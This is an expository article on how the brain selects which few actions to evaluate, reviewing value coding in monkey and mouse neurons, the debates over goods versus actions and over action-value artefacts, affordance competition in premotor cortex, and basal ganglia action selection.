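# How the Brain Selects Which Few Actions to Evaluate

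## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Option generation is the process that brings a few possible actions to mind before a person or an animal chooses among them. Someone deciding what to cook for dinner could make thousands of dishes but normally considers only a handful. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to make decisions of this kind and then list every option they had considered. People typically remembered between two and four. A person can't choose a dish that never came to mind, however much they would have enjoyed it, so option generation strongly affects what people do.

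Most research on decision making starts after the options have been set. A typical experiment offers participants two buttons, two snacks or two gambles and measures how they choose between them. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, trace this practice to economics, whose formal theories assume that the chooser has a finite and completely known set of actions. The practice gives experimenters control, and they have learned a great deal from it about how people and animals compare options. In ordinary life, however, people are seldom given a set of options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, describe a traveller who has just missed a train and has to come up with possible ways to spend the time until the next one.

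### The steps of a choice

Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, divided a choice into five steps, a framework many later researchers have used. In the first step, representation, the brain registers internal states such as hunger, external states such as what is in the fridge, and possible courses of action. Valuation then assigns each action under consideration a value, which ideally predicts the benefit the action will bring. Action selection compares the values and settles on one action. After the meal, outcome evaluation measures how good the result was, and learning uses that measure to adjust the other steps and improve later choices.

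They offered this framework as a useful way to organize the field and left open how closely it matches what the brain does. They did not know, for instance, whether valuation must finish before selection begins or the two run in parallel. But the framework makes the testable prediction that the brain computes a separate value signal for every action under consideration.

Rangel and colleagues had little to report about representation. Their open questions included how the brain determines which actions to value and which to ignore, and whether there is a limit on how many an animal can consider at a time. In discussing learning, they said that humans and other animals can produce a very large number of behaviours but have limited computing power, so the brain must learn to call up the most advantageous behaviours in each situation. If that is right, experience shapes which actions the brain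 considers as well as the values it assigns to them.

### Expected subjective value

The expected subjective value of an action is how good the action is for the chooser, averaged over its possible outcomes by their probability. Write p(x) for the probability that the action leads to outcome x, and v(x) for how much the chooser values that outcome. Then

expected subjective value = Σ p(x) × v(x)

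where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes the action might have.

An example from *A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation* (Muehlhauser, 2011) shows why the word "subjective" is there. A red box has a 10% chance of holding a million dollars and is otherwise empty. A blue box holds $10,000 for certain. In dollars, the red box is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 on average, ten times as much as the blue one. But a million dollars may not be a hundred times as good as $10,000 to the person who receives it, since extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty. If $10,000 is worth 1 unit to her and a million dollars is worth 8, the red box is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 units on average and the blue box is worth 1, so she takes the blue box.

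The value of an action also depends on the effort it takes. In *Neural computations associated with goal-directed choice*, Rangel and Hare describe a hungry animal at the foot of a Y-shaped maze. The left arm leads to a food it likes very much, but it has to swim to get there. The right arm leads to a plainer food. Rangel and Hare define the value of an action as the value of what it brings minus the cost of performing it, and when the results are uncertain, they average both over the possible outcomes. The left arm is the better choice only if the difference in value between the foods is greater than the cost of the swim.

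The formula comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of risky choice in economics. Its well-known rival, prospect theory, measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and distorts the probabilities, usually by giving small ones too much weight. Rangel and colleagues say prospect theory explains some behaviour that expected utility theory does not. Which formula is right makes little difference to the question of which actions get a value at all, because both apply to an action already under consideration.

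### What a person could do and what a person considers

The choice set is every action open to the chooser in a situation, whether or not she thinks of it. The consideration set is the few of those actions that she evaluates, and each one is called a candidate.

The choice set is far larger than the consideration set. Smaldino and Richerson describe a customer walking into a restaurant, who probably considers only where to sit. The customer could also start singing, dance on a table, lie down for a nap, hit the head waiter or rob the place, but nearly everyone leaves these options out of the consideration set. The consideration set can change quickly. If the customer is a jealous man and the waiter has recently gone off with his girlfriend, he may consider hitting the waiter, even if he then decides against it.

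Smaldino and Richerson allow that people can consider an action without being aware of it, as do Kalis and colleagues. This makes consideration sets hard to measure, because a list that someone writes down after choosing can contain only the candidates she noticed and still remembers. A candidate can also be an action that the person cannot take. In an example from Kalis and colleagues, someone thinks of going to the Rijksmuseum tomorrow without knowing that it will be closed. The consideration set therefore lies inside the choice set only when the chooser is right about what she can do.

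### Two kinds of value and three valuation systems

A person can estimate the value of a candidate action in more than one way. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good the action has been across past situations, so it doesn't reflect what is special about the present one. A context-specific value is an estimate of how good the action would be now, worked out from its likely consequences. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the cached value is "steak is good", while the context-specific value reflects the fact that tonight's guest is a vegetarian. Computer scientists call using cached values model-free, because it needs no model of what causes what, and they call working out context-specific values model-based.

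Cached values are cheap to use because the work is already done. Rangel and colleagues describe how trial and error could build them up. In its simplest form, for an action whose reward arrives at once and has no further consequences, the rule is

new value = old value + η × (reward − old value)

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If the reward is better than the stored value, the stored value goes up a little, and if it is worse the value goes down a little. The full version also counts the rewards that the next situation is likely to bring. With enough practice in a stable environment the stored value comes close to the reward that the action really yields on average.

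Many researchers divide valuation in the brain among a Pavlovian, a habitual and a goal-directed system. The Pavlovian system assigns value to a small set of responses that evolution has prepared, such as approaching a sign of food or avoiding a sign of pain. The habitual system can assign value to many actions, but only after repeated experience, and it stores the values for later use. The goal-directed system links an action to its outcome and then assigns that outcome its current value. Rangel and colleagues stress that these are styles of computation. The systems probably share some parts, and researchers still dispute how many systems there are.

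The standard way to tell habit from goal-directed choice is the devaluation test. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, feeds the rat until it wants no more, and then gives it the lever again. A goal-directed valuation of the lever drops immediately because the food is now worth very little to the rat, while a habitual valuation falls only gradually, as the rat presses and gets nothing it wants. If the cached value of pressing is 10 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the first such press lowers the value to 9 and the second to 8.1. So a rat that keeps pressing is relying on a cached value, and a rat that stops at once has taken the food's new worth into account.

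Nathaniel Daw and colleagues suggested in 2005 that when the habitual and goal-directed systems conflict, the one with the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour. Habits would then gradually take over as practice makes their values more reliable. This theory addresses which estimate of an action is used, and assumes that the action is already a candidate.

### Why the selection of candidates is a puzzle

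Choosing which actions to evaluate seems to require evaluating them first. To put lentil soup on her short list and leave out a bowl of dry flour, the cook apparently needs some idea of how good each would be. But if she has to estimate the value of every dish to make the list, the list saves her no work. At one second per dish, a thousand dishes would take her more than a quarter of an hour, and dinner is only one of the many decisions she makes in a day.

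Starting with every possible action and eliminating the bad ones does not help. Smaldino and Richerson point out that the list of useless actions is effectively endless, and that even marking an action as irrelevant requires considering it. They connect this with the frame problem, the old question in cognitive science and artificial intelligence of how a reasoner with limited time can attend only to what is relevant to its task. In their view, a model that solved the frame problem for an actor as complex as a human would in effect explain how options arise.

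People can avoid going through the whole list by considering one option at a time and stopping when they find a good one, but they still have to choose which option to consider next. Theories of sequential search explain when to stop, some of them very well, but not how to make that choice. A mouse looking for a nest site, for example, can settle for the best place it has found or keep going, in which case it must decide where to look next. Goals narrow the options but still leave many. Someone who wants to lose weight will think about food and exercise more than about tap dancing, yet there are countless things to eat and countless ways to exercise.

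Kalis and colleagues also observe that the options that come to mind are rarely neutral. People do not, for example, consider buying seven cans of tomatoes and then consider buying eight. The options they think of usually seem at least somewhat worth doing, as if some evaluation had already taken place.

Choosing which actions to evaluate is circular only if the first valuation is of the same kind as the second and takes as much computation. The early sorting may rely on something that takes less, such as a stored value, an instinct, a feature of the surroundings or a rule of thumb. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, for example, argues that a learned shortcut can often find the best action without calculating every option's value. Experiments are needed to determine which of these mechanisms people and animals use.

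### From Simon to neuroeconomics

Much of twentieth-century economics did not need to ask which options people evaluate, because Milton Friedman and others held only that people behave as if they maximized expected utility, not that anyone performs the calculation. In work beginning in 1955, Herbert Simon argued that people have too little time and computing power to compare everything they could do, an approach that became known as bounded rationality. In 1956 he described satisficing, in which a person takes the first option that is good enough.

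Researchers who studied shoppers then named the short list the consideration set. John Howard and Jagdish Sheth wrote about consideration sets in 1969, and in 1990 John Hauser and Birger Wernerfelt proposed that the expected utility of products could predict which of them a consumer considers. Their proposal included the idea that value plays a part before the final choice, but it did not explain where in the mind or brain that value would come from.

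Neuroeconomics, which combines economic models with brain recordings, supplied much of that account for choices among given options. By 2008, researchers could distinguish cached from goal-directed value by experiment, and Rangel and colleagues could specify the missing first step, which is how the brain comes up with the options. Progress on that step was slow. In 2013, Kalis and colleagues proposed defining an option as a representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, agreed with them but replied that they had explained what option generation is and not how it happens. He called for computational models that would force researchers to state their assumptions and would yield testable predictions.

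Such models and experiments now exist, and the review *How We Know What Not To Think* (2019) draws on work from across the cognitive sciences. It is less settled whether and how the brain selects, from many alternatives, the ones it currently needs to represent. The abstract of *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (2026), a study of rats foraging among several patches, still describes this as unknown, then presents new evidence.

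The answer also matters for teaching an AI what people want. A system that learns preferences from choices can conclude only that the chosen action seemed better than the others the person considered. If a cook makes pasta every night, the system cannot tell from her choices alone whether she likes it more than risotto or never thinks of risotto.

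## How neurons encode the value of an option

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron encodes the value of an option if its firing rate, the number of spikes it fires per second, consistently rises or consistently falls as the option becomes worth more to the animal. To find such a neuron, an experimenter makes an option better or worse without changing what the animal sees or does, and checks whether the firing rate changes.

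In *Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Expected Value Computation*, monkeys looked at pie charts that varied the amount and probability of a fluid reward separately. The number of green segments showed the amount, from 0.1 to 1.0 ml, and the number of blue segments showed the probability. A 0.4 chance of 0.9 ml and a 0.9 chance of 0.4 ml both yield 0.36 ml on average, so a neuron that encodes expected value should fire at about the same rate for both, unlike one that encodes only the amount.

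Different types of reward have no common unit, so the experimenter has to work out their subjective values from the animal's choices. Suppose a monkey is as likely to choose one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice. One drop of grape juice is then worth three drops of apple juice to that monkey, and the experimenter can put every offer of either juice on one scale. The last step is usually a regression, which fits the line

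firing rate = a + b × value

to the data and tests whether the slope b differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

### The value of a movement

In one of the experiments that started neuroeconomics, Platt and Glimcher (1999), in *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, looked for value in the control of eye movements. They recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys, which helps turn what the animal sees into eye movements. For each neuron, they first found the location that made it fire most when the monkey looked there. Then, in total darkness, the monkey looked at a central light while two more lights came on, one at the neuron's preferred location and one elsewhere. The central light turned red or green to show which of the two the monkey had to look at for a drop of juice.

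Platt and Glimcher changed the amount of juice for each movement between blocks of about 100 trials. One neuron fired more when a look to its preferred place earned 0.26 ml than when the same movement earned 0.09 ml. Of the 40 neurons tested, 62.5% carried information about the expected amount of juice at some point in the trial. For another 20 neurons, they kept the juice constant and changed how often the monkey had to make each movement, and 75% of these carried information about that probability. Both effects were strongest before the central light changed colour, when the monkey did not yet know which movement would earn juice. After that, the firing mostly reflected the movement itself.

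In a second experiment, two monkeys could look at either light. The larger a light's share of the juice, the more often they chose it, with an average correlation of 0.89. Platt and Glimcher measured subjective value as the difference between the rewards the monkey had received from the two movements over the previous ten trials. In 56% of 36 neurons, firing varied with this measure. Some of the effect appeared before the two lights came on, so it was not just a response to seeing an attractive target.

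The neurons in these experiments could have encoded either the value of one movement or its advantage over the other. In the first experiment, the total juice for the two movements stayed the same, so whenever one movement became better the other became worse. In the second, the measure of value was itself a difference. Leathers and Olson objected in 2012 that LIP neurons encode the salience of a cue, not the value of an action. Salience is how strongly something attracts attention, and a cue for a large loss can be as salient as a cue for a large gain.

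Samejima and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, used a task that can separate the value of an action from the choice of it. They recorded from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals carried by dopamine about whether rewards were better or worse than expected. Two monkeys held a handle for a second and then turned it left or right to get either 0.2 ml or 0.07 ml of water. The probability of the larger reward stayed fixed for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed. Besides a block in which both turns had a 50% chance, there were four types:

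| Block | Chance of large reward for left turn | Chance of large reward for right turn | Better turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–50 | 90% | 50% | left |
| 50–10 | 50% | 10% | left |
| 10–50 | 10% | 50% | right |
| 50–90 | 50% | 90% | right |

A neuron that encodes the value of the left turn should fire differently in the 90–50 and 10–50 blocks, because that value changes from 90% to 10%. It should fire equally in the 50–10 and 50–90 blocks, because the left turn's value stays at 50% even though the monkey's preferred turn changes. A neuron that encodes the monkey's upcoming choice should fire differently in both comparisons.

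Samejima and colleagues recorded 504 neurons and analysed the 142 that were active enough during the task. The firing of 24 neurons varied with the value of the left turn only, 31 with the value of the right turn only, and 16 with the difference between the two values. Of the 55 neurons that seemed to encode the value of a single action, 43 (30% of all those analysed) showed no relation to which way the monkey turned or how fast it moved. Samejima and colleagues also estimated the values trial by trial with a model that learns from past rewards. The model predicted the monkeys' choices, and the firing of some neurons changed along with its estimates. If the firing does represent action values, these neurons encode cached values.

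### The value of a good

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred the value of each offer from the monkeys' choices and found neurons whose firing changed with that value. The firing did not depend on which side each juice was on or what movement the monkey made to get it.

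Researchers now divide these neurons into three groups. Offer value cells encode the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells encode the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and chosen juice cells encode which juice it chooses. These values are subjective. When a monkey has drunk enough of one reward to want it less, the responses of orbitofrontal neurons change along with its choices. Researchers don't yet know where the brain first computes the value of an offer. One possibility is a taste area upstream, and *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) describes neurons there that represent the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the juice the monkey chose.

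Most evidence from people comes from brain scans that measure changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the activity of very many neurons at once. According to the review *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes, reflects how much people will pay for foods in an auction. These scans can show that a region is sensitive to value, but not whether different neurons encode the values of different offers.

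A neuron's firing could vary with value without affecting the choice. To test for an effect, Padoa-Schioppa and three colleagues at Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis passed weak electric currents into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. They predicted that a current exciting the offer value cells for both juices equally would bias choices toward the juice with the wider range of values, because these cells adjust to the range available and each spike represents more value when the range is wide. Suppose that the value of grape juice ranges from 0 to 10 units and that of apple juice from 0 to 2, and that the neurons for each juice fire at 0 to 20 spikes per second. One extra spike per second then adds half a unit to the value of the grape juice but only a tenth of a unit to that of the apple juice, so the monkey should choose grape juice more often.

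The monkeys' choices followed this pattern. Over 96 sessions with a current of 50 microamperes, the bias towards the juice with the wider range of values grew with the difference between the two ranges. Currents of 100 microamperes or more made choices more erratic instead. In a later experiment, reported in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of the two values without changing the values themselves. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced a related area in mice, and the relative value of two juices began to shift erratically.

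Together, these experiments are good evidence that orbitofrontal activity helps determine choices between juices. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably underlies choices of investments, careers and spouses, but this is conjecture because the animals chose only between drinks.

### Goods or actions

Neuroeconomists have argued for years about whether the brain assigns values to actions, such as grasping a peach, or to goods, such as the peach. The results from LIP and the striatum suggest that it values actions, while the orbitofrontal results suggest that it values goods and works out the movement afterwards.

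Effort is a difficulty for the goods view because it depends on what the animal has to do to get an option. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, therefore had two monkeys choose between juices that required more or less effortful eye movements, and recorded from 786 orbitofrontal neurons. The responses typically did not depend on where an offer appeared. Some neurons encoded the value of a particular juice, while others encoded the value of the option that required more effort or the one that required less. So the orbitofrontal cortex can take effort into account as a feature of the offer, like flavour.

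*Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* describes recordings from the same monkeys performing the same task. Neurons in this region, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, encoded the eye movement that the monkey made but not the values of the offers. Orbitofrontal neurons showed the opposite pattern. One would expect this if the brain first chose a good and then turned the choice into a movement.

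The LIP and striatal neurons support the view that the brain assigns values to actions, as do neurons in premotor cortex that prepare several movements at once, which the next section describes. The mouse experiment also complicates the goods view, because Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three groups of neurons in mice as in monkeys, but in mice they encoded the value of the offer at a particular location. Some brain regions may encode the value of goods and others the value of actions.

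Many neuroeconomists think the goods view has prevailed. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, makes two objections. The first is that a comparison of the two models should cover all their assumptions about how the mind and brain work, and that real-world decisions cannot be explained without some of the action view's assumptions. The second is that the goods view serves as a definition of economic choice, which would arbitrarily exclude other choices from economics. The first objection matters more here. Getting the juice in the laboratory takes only an eye movement, but for someone picking peaches from a tree, the best peach depends partly on which branches she can reach and whether she can keep her balance.

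The two views differ on what option generation has to produce. If the brain values goods, option generation must bring the peach to mind rather than the plum or the bread, and the peach counts as one candidate no matter how many ways there are to reach it. If the brain values actions, reaching with the left hand and climbing the ladder are separate candidates, and what a person considers will depend more on where she is standing and what is within reach. Many everyday options, such as leaving a party early or apologizing to a friend, are easier to describe as actions than as goods.

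### Neurons that only seem to encode action values

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) argued that the evidence for action values in the striatum could be a statistical artefact, and described two ways this could happen.

The first arises because firing rates can drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the task. Action values also change slowly, since the animal learns them over many trials. Two slowly drifting quantities will often appear related by chance, but standard tests treat every trial as independent evidence and so underestimate how often this happens. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing wandered at random and matched them with trials of a simulated task like that of Samejima and colleagues. The standard analysis classified 42% of the neurons as action-value neurons, when a sound test should have classified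 slightly less than 10% that way.

The same analysis also identified 42% of simulated neurons that really did encode the value of one action. With these settings, it could not distinguish a real action-value neuron from one that merely drifted. The paper does not claim that striatal neurons drift in exactly this way, and the error rate falls when the drift is smaller. But other slow changes, such as trends and oscillations, can cause the same error.

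The second problem concerns neurons that encode how likely the animal is to choose an action. In the learning model that many researchers use, the probability of turning left is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_L − Q_R)))

where Q_L and Q_R are the values of the two turns and β sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference between them. If β is 2.5, both the 90–50 block and the 50–10 block give a probability of 73%, because the difference in value is 0.4 in each. A neuron that encodes this probability should be related to both values, with its firing going up with one and down with the other. In noisy data, however, one relation often passes the test for significance while the other just fails. The standard analysis then counts the neuron as encoding the value of a single action.

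Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also reanalysed recordings in which earlier work had identified action-value neurons. They used a method that is not confounded by drift and could not detect any action values. They limited their conclusion to action values in the striatum, but drift is also a reason for caution about the LIP results, since Platt and Glimcher changed the rewards in long blocks too. It is less of a problem for the orbitofrontal results, because the amounts of juice on offer in those experiments change from trial to trial.

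Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, where they argued that action-value signals are robust and spread over several parts of the brain. The disagreement matters because Rangel and colleagues predicted that the brain computes a separate value for every action under consideration, and neurons that encode only a preference between two actions would not confirm that prediction.

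Stimulation avoids the problem of drift because the experimenter decides on which trials to apply the current. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, monkeys saw an object and could release a button to choose it. Neurons in the lower part of the striatum carried signals related to the object's value and the monkey's choice, and their activity shifted from value towards choice as the decision progressed. The experimenters stimulated 56 sites on half of the trials. Stimulation made the monkey more likely to choose the object at some sites and less likely at others, especially when the object was of medium value. This shows that the region influences choices between objects, but not whether other striatal neurons encode the values of left and right turns.

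### The case against value in the brain

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain normally computes economic value anywhere. By value they mean a single number for each item, on a scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but think people make most choices without them. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without putting a value on either. Someone looking for an apartment can compare the rents first and then, if these are similar, the neighbourhoods, without giving any apartment an overall score.

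They also question whether the recordings show that neurons encode value. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a preference between two rewards than a value assigned to each one. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, likewise found that many neurons encoded the difference in value between two options when the second one appeared. Because most experiments use only a few options, a neuron that encodes the identity of one of them can appear to encode value.

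Hayden and Niv propose that the brain may instead learn directly what to do. Such a learner has a tendency to perform each action, which rises after a better result than expected and falls after a worse one. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then always takes one of the best actions but has no record that two drops are better than one.

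An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues fits this account. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then had to choose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair. They tended to choose the one that sometimes brought punishment, which had been the right choice in its own pair, even though the one that sometimes brought a reward was worth more.

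Researchers have replied to the objection about relative value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that most responses to a juice stayed the same whichever juice was the alternative. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* confirms that offer value cells adjust to the range of values on offer. But monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range changes, so the brain must correct for the adjustment before it makes a choice. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* even calls the recording and stimulation results a long-sought validation of the idea of value.

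The stimulation results are the strongest of these replies because the bias went in the direction that the value ranges predicted, which a general disturbance of attention or movement would not obviously cause. But a scale for comparing two juices is much narrower than a common scale for juice, money and friendship. Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test of whether two offers of 0.05 ml together produce the same pattern of activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had run it.

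If the brain directly learns which actions to favor, experience may narrow down familiar actions without any valuation at the moment of choice, because people would already have strong tendencies toward a few actions and weak ones toward the rest. This would not explain how people come to consider an action they have never tried.

### Options supplied by the experimenter

In all of these recording and stimulation experiments, the experimenters chose the options. Platt and Glimcher first had each monkey look at lights drawn from several hundred positions, then picked two for the choice task. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how the brain generates options. The animals had also practiced extensively with the options before the recordings. One monkey in the handle experiment worked through 2,084 blocks of at least 30 trials, or more than 60,000 choices between turning left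 and turning right.

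## Candidates supplied by the surroundings and by instinct

Outside the laboratory, an animal's surroundings make some actions possible and others impossible. A monkey can grasp a branch within reach, and a mouse can squeeze through a wide enough gap. The psychologist James Gibson called these opportunities for action "affordances". If the brain starts to prepare such actions simply because the animal sees its surroundings, the animal gets a short list of candidates without searching the choice set.

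### How possible movements compete

Cisek (2007), in *Cortical mechanisms of action selection*, proposed the affordance competition hypothesis. An animal must always choose among the actions now possible and settle the details of how to perform them. Cisek argued that the brain does both at once, so it has already partly planned several movements by the time it chooses one. In the traditional view, the brain decides first and plans the movement afterwards.

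*Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices* (Cisek and Kalaska, 2010) describes how the brain generates possible movements from what it sees. The process begins in the dorsal stream, a pathway from the visual cortex at the back of the brain to the parietal cortex near the top. The dorsal stream uses the positions and shapes of objects to work out details of possible movements, such as the direction of a reach or how wide the hand opens. It can do this for several objects at once, and separate parts of the parietal cortex handle looking, reaching and grasping.

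The parietal and premotor cortex then represent the possible movements as activity in maps. Each neuron in a map fires most for movements in one direction, so a peach on the left and a plum on the right produce two peaks of activity. Neurons tuned to different movements inhibit one another, so each peak tends to weaken the other.

Signals from other regions bias this competition. A second visual pathway, the ventral stream, identifies the objects. The orbitofrontal cortex supplies their value, other prefrontal areas supply rules, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, supply predictions of reward. Eventually one peak becomes strong enough to suppress the rest, and the animal makes the movement it represents. The same areas then guide the movement as it happens.

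In this arrangement, the brain does not need a step that turns a chosen good into a movement, because it specifies the movement before it makes the choice. The peach's value only has to strengthen the reach towards it.

Several findings fit the idea that the brain prepares possible movements before it chooses one. When a monkey sees a target but does not yet know whether to look at it or reach for it, neurons start to fire in the parietal areas for both movements. Premotor neurons reflect possible movements of both hands until the monkey learns which hand to use. In monkeys and in people, parietal activity is stronger when an object is within reach, as we would expect if the activity reflected what they could do with the object.

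The number of candidates can also change as the animal moves. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, describe a mouse running towards an obstacle. From a distance, the possible directions blend into one path straight ahead. As the mouse gets closer, the path ahead becomes useless and the directions separate into a left turn and a right turn, although nothing new has come into view.

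In one of Cisek and Pastor-Bernier's experiments, monkeys moved a cursor to one of two targets that offered a low, medium or high reward. A premotor neuron fired more when the target in its preferred direction became more valuable, and less when the other target did. When only one target was on the screen, reward size made no difference. The researchers conclude that these neurons reflect the state of the competition between actions and do not encode value itself. Signals about the targets' positions also appeared earlier than signals about their relative reward.

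They give most weight to the effect of the distance between the targets. The value of the other target changed a neuron's firing much more when the targets were 120° or 180° apart than when they were 60° apart. An account based on value alone would not predict this, because three drops of juice are better than two whatever the angle. But if the competition takes place in a map of movements, similar movements should compete less, because the animal can start in a direction between them and decide later.

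Another task showed when the competition ended. Every 200 milliseconds, one of fifteen tokens jumped into one of two targets, and monkeys could guess at any time which target would receive the majority. Premotor activity followed the changing odds. About 280 milliseconds before the movement, activity in neurons for the chosen target reached a consistent peak. At the same time, in the primary motor cortex, which helps to produce the movement, neurons for the other target rapidly became less active. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier interpret this as when the monkey committed to a target.

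### One movement plan or two

*Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (Cisek and Kalaska, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that the premotor cortex represents competing movements at the same time. A monkey saw two possible reach targets, and a later cue identified the correct one. Of the task-related neurons with a preferred direction, 43% fired when either target lay near that direction. The population as a whole carried two signals, one for each reach, until the cue appeared. Then the signal for the correct target grew and the other signal fell. The activity predicted the monkey's choice even when the monkey chose wrongly.

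Cisek and Kalaska recorded neurons one at a time and averaged the activity over many trials. Such an average cannot by itself show that both signals were present on the same trial, because it would also contain both if the monkey planned a left reach on half the trials and a right reach on the other half. Cisek and Kalaska used a further test to rule out this possibility.

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, argued that the test can mistake a bias toward one target for two simultaneous plans. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second when the monkey plans a reach to the right, 5 when it plans one to the left, and 10 when it plans one up or down. If the monkey guesses evenly between left and right, the neuron exceeds 10 on half the trials, and the test correctly finds single plans. If the monkey plans both reaches,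 the neuron might fire at 15 on every trial and so always exceed 10. But it would also exceed 10 on nearly all trials if the monkey almost always planned the right reach first. Neurons that prefer the left would not reveal this bias, because they would respond weakly to the pair of targets, and the test keeps only neurons that respond strongly to it. When Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey with such a bias, the test wrongly indicated two plans.

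The researchers avoided averaging by recording 108 to 154 premotor neurons at once in each session. Two monkeys saw two targets on opposite sides of a screen, then a blank, and then a cue showing which target was correct. On other trials only one target appeared, which gave the researchers a pattern of activity for each planned reach. By using these patterns to read the activity during the blank, they could tell the direction of the coming reach on 97% of single-target trials for one monkey and 98% for the other.

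They then measured how closely the activity on two-target trials resembled both reaches at once, on an index from 0 to 1:

| Activity during the blank | Above 0.2, monkey C | Above 0.2, monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One target shown | 3% | 1% |
| Two targets shown | 6% | 3% |
| Simulation of two plans held together | 84% | 87% |

The monkeys therefore seemed to plan one reach at a time, and they favoured some reaches over others. In one session, 88% of the activity on left–right trials indicated a reach to the right, and when the monkey was free to choose, it went right on 11 of 16 trials. The first plan also tended to persist. The monkeys went to the wrong target on 16% and 27% of two-target trials, and on over 90% of these errors they either kept to their first plan despite the cue or returned to it after briefly switching.

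This is stronger evidence about what happens on a single trial than the averages from 2005, but it comes from a different task. Dekleva and colleagues point out that their monkeys had nothing to memorize and little time pressure, so planning one reach and switching if necessary may have been good enough. They also acknowledge that double plans might develop after long training. The index measures whether activity is a mixture of the patterns seen with one target, so it might miss a second option held in another form or in another brain region.

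The same objection applies to the experiment on reward. If a monkey first plans a reach to the better target on most trials, the average firing for a target will rise and fall with its relative reward even if only one plan exists at a time. The distance effect could arise in the same way. When the targets are 60° apart, a neuron that fires most for one target still fires fairly strongly when the monkey plans a reach to the other, so changing which target the monkey plans for would alter the neuron's average firing less than when the targets are 180° apart.

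Other work supports both sides. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* also followed single decisions and found that monkeys usually settled on one reach quickly, but sometimes changed their minds and sometimes briefly had no clear plan. On the other side, Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues (2016) gave monkeys only noisy information about where a single target was (*Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*). The more uncertain the information, the more strongly premotor neurons represented unlikely directions. The premotor cortex may be able to hold a spread of directions around a best guess without holding two opposite plans.

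*Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* found that people reacted more slowly when they chose between two targets than when they reached for one, but they also stopped the movement more successfully. It attributes both results to competing plans that weaken each other. A single plan held with less confidence could produce the same behaviour.

If only one plan exists at a time, the surroundings can still supply the candidates, but the premotor cortex would plan them one after another. Their order would then matter a lot, because the first plan has an advantage over later ones.

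### How the basal ganglia release an action

An animal has one mouth and one set of legs, and several systems in its brain may need them at once. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, called this the selection problem and proposed that the basal ganglia evolved as a central switch to solve it. One advantage of this design is that it needs few connections. If ten systems all inhibit one another directly, they need 90 connections, and an eleventh system adds 20 more. With a central switch, each system needs only one connection in and one out, so ten systems need 20 connections and an eleventh adds two.

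The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the brain areas that produce movement, so at rest they suppress every action. The direct pathway reduces this inhibition for one action. When neurons in the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia, receive a signal in favour of that action, they inhibit the output neurons that were suppressing it, and the movement can begin.

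Other pathways suppress competing actions. The subthalamic nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, excites output neurons over a wide area, which strengthens their inhibition of many actions at once. It receives signals directly from the cortex and through the indirect pathway, in which a different set of neurons in the striatum acts on it through the globus pallidus. The chosen action can still proceed because the direct pathway inhibits the output neurons for that action more strongly than the subthalamic nucleus excites them.

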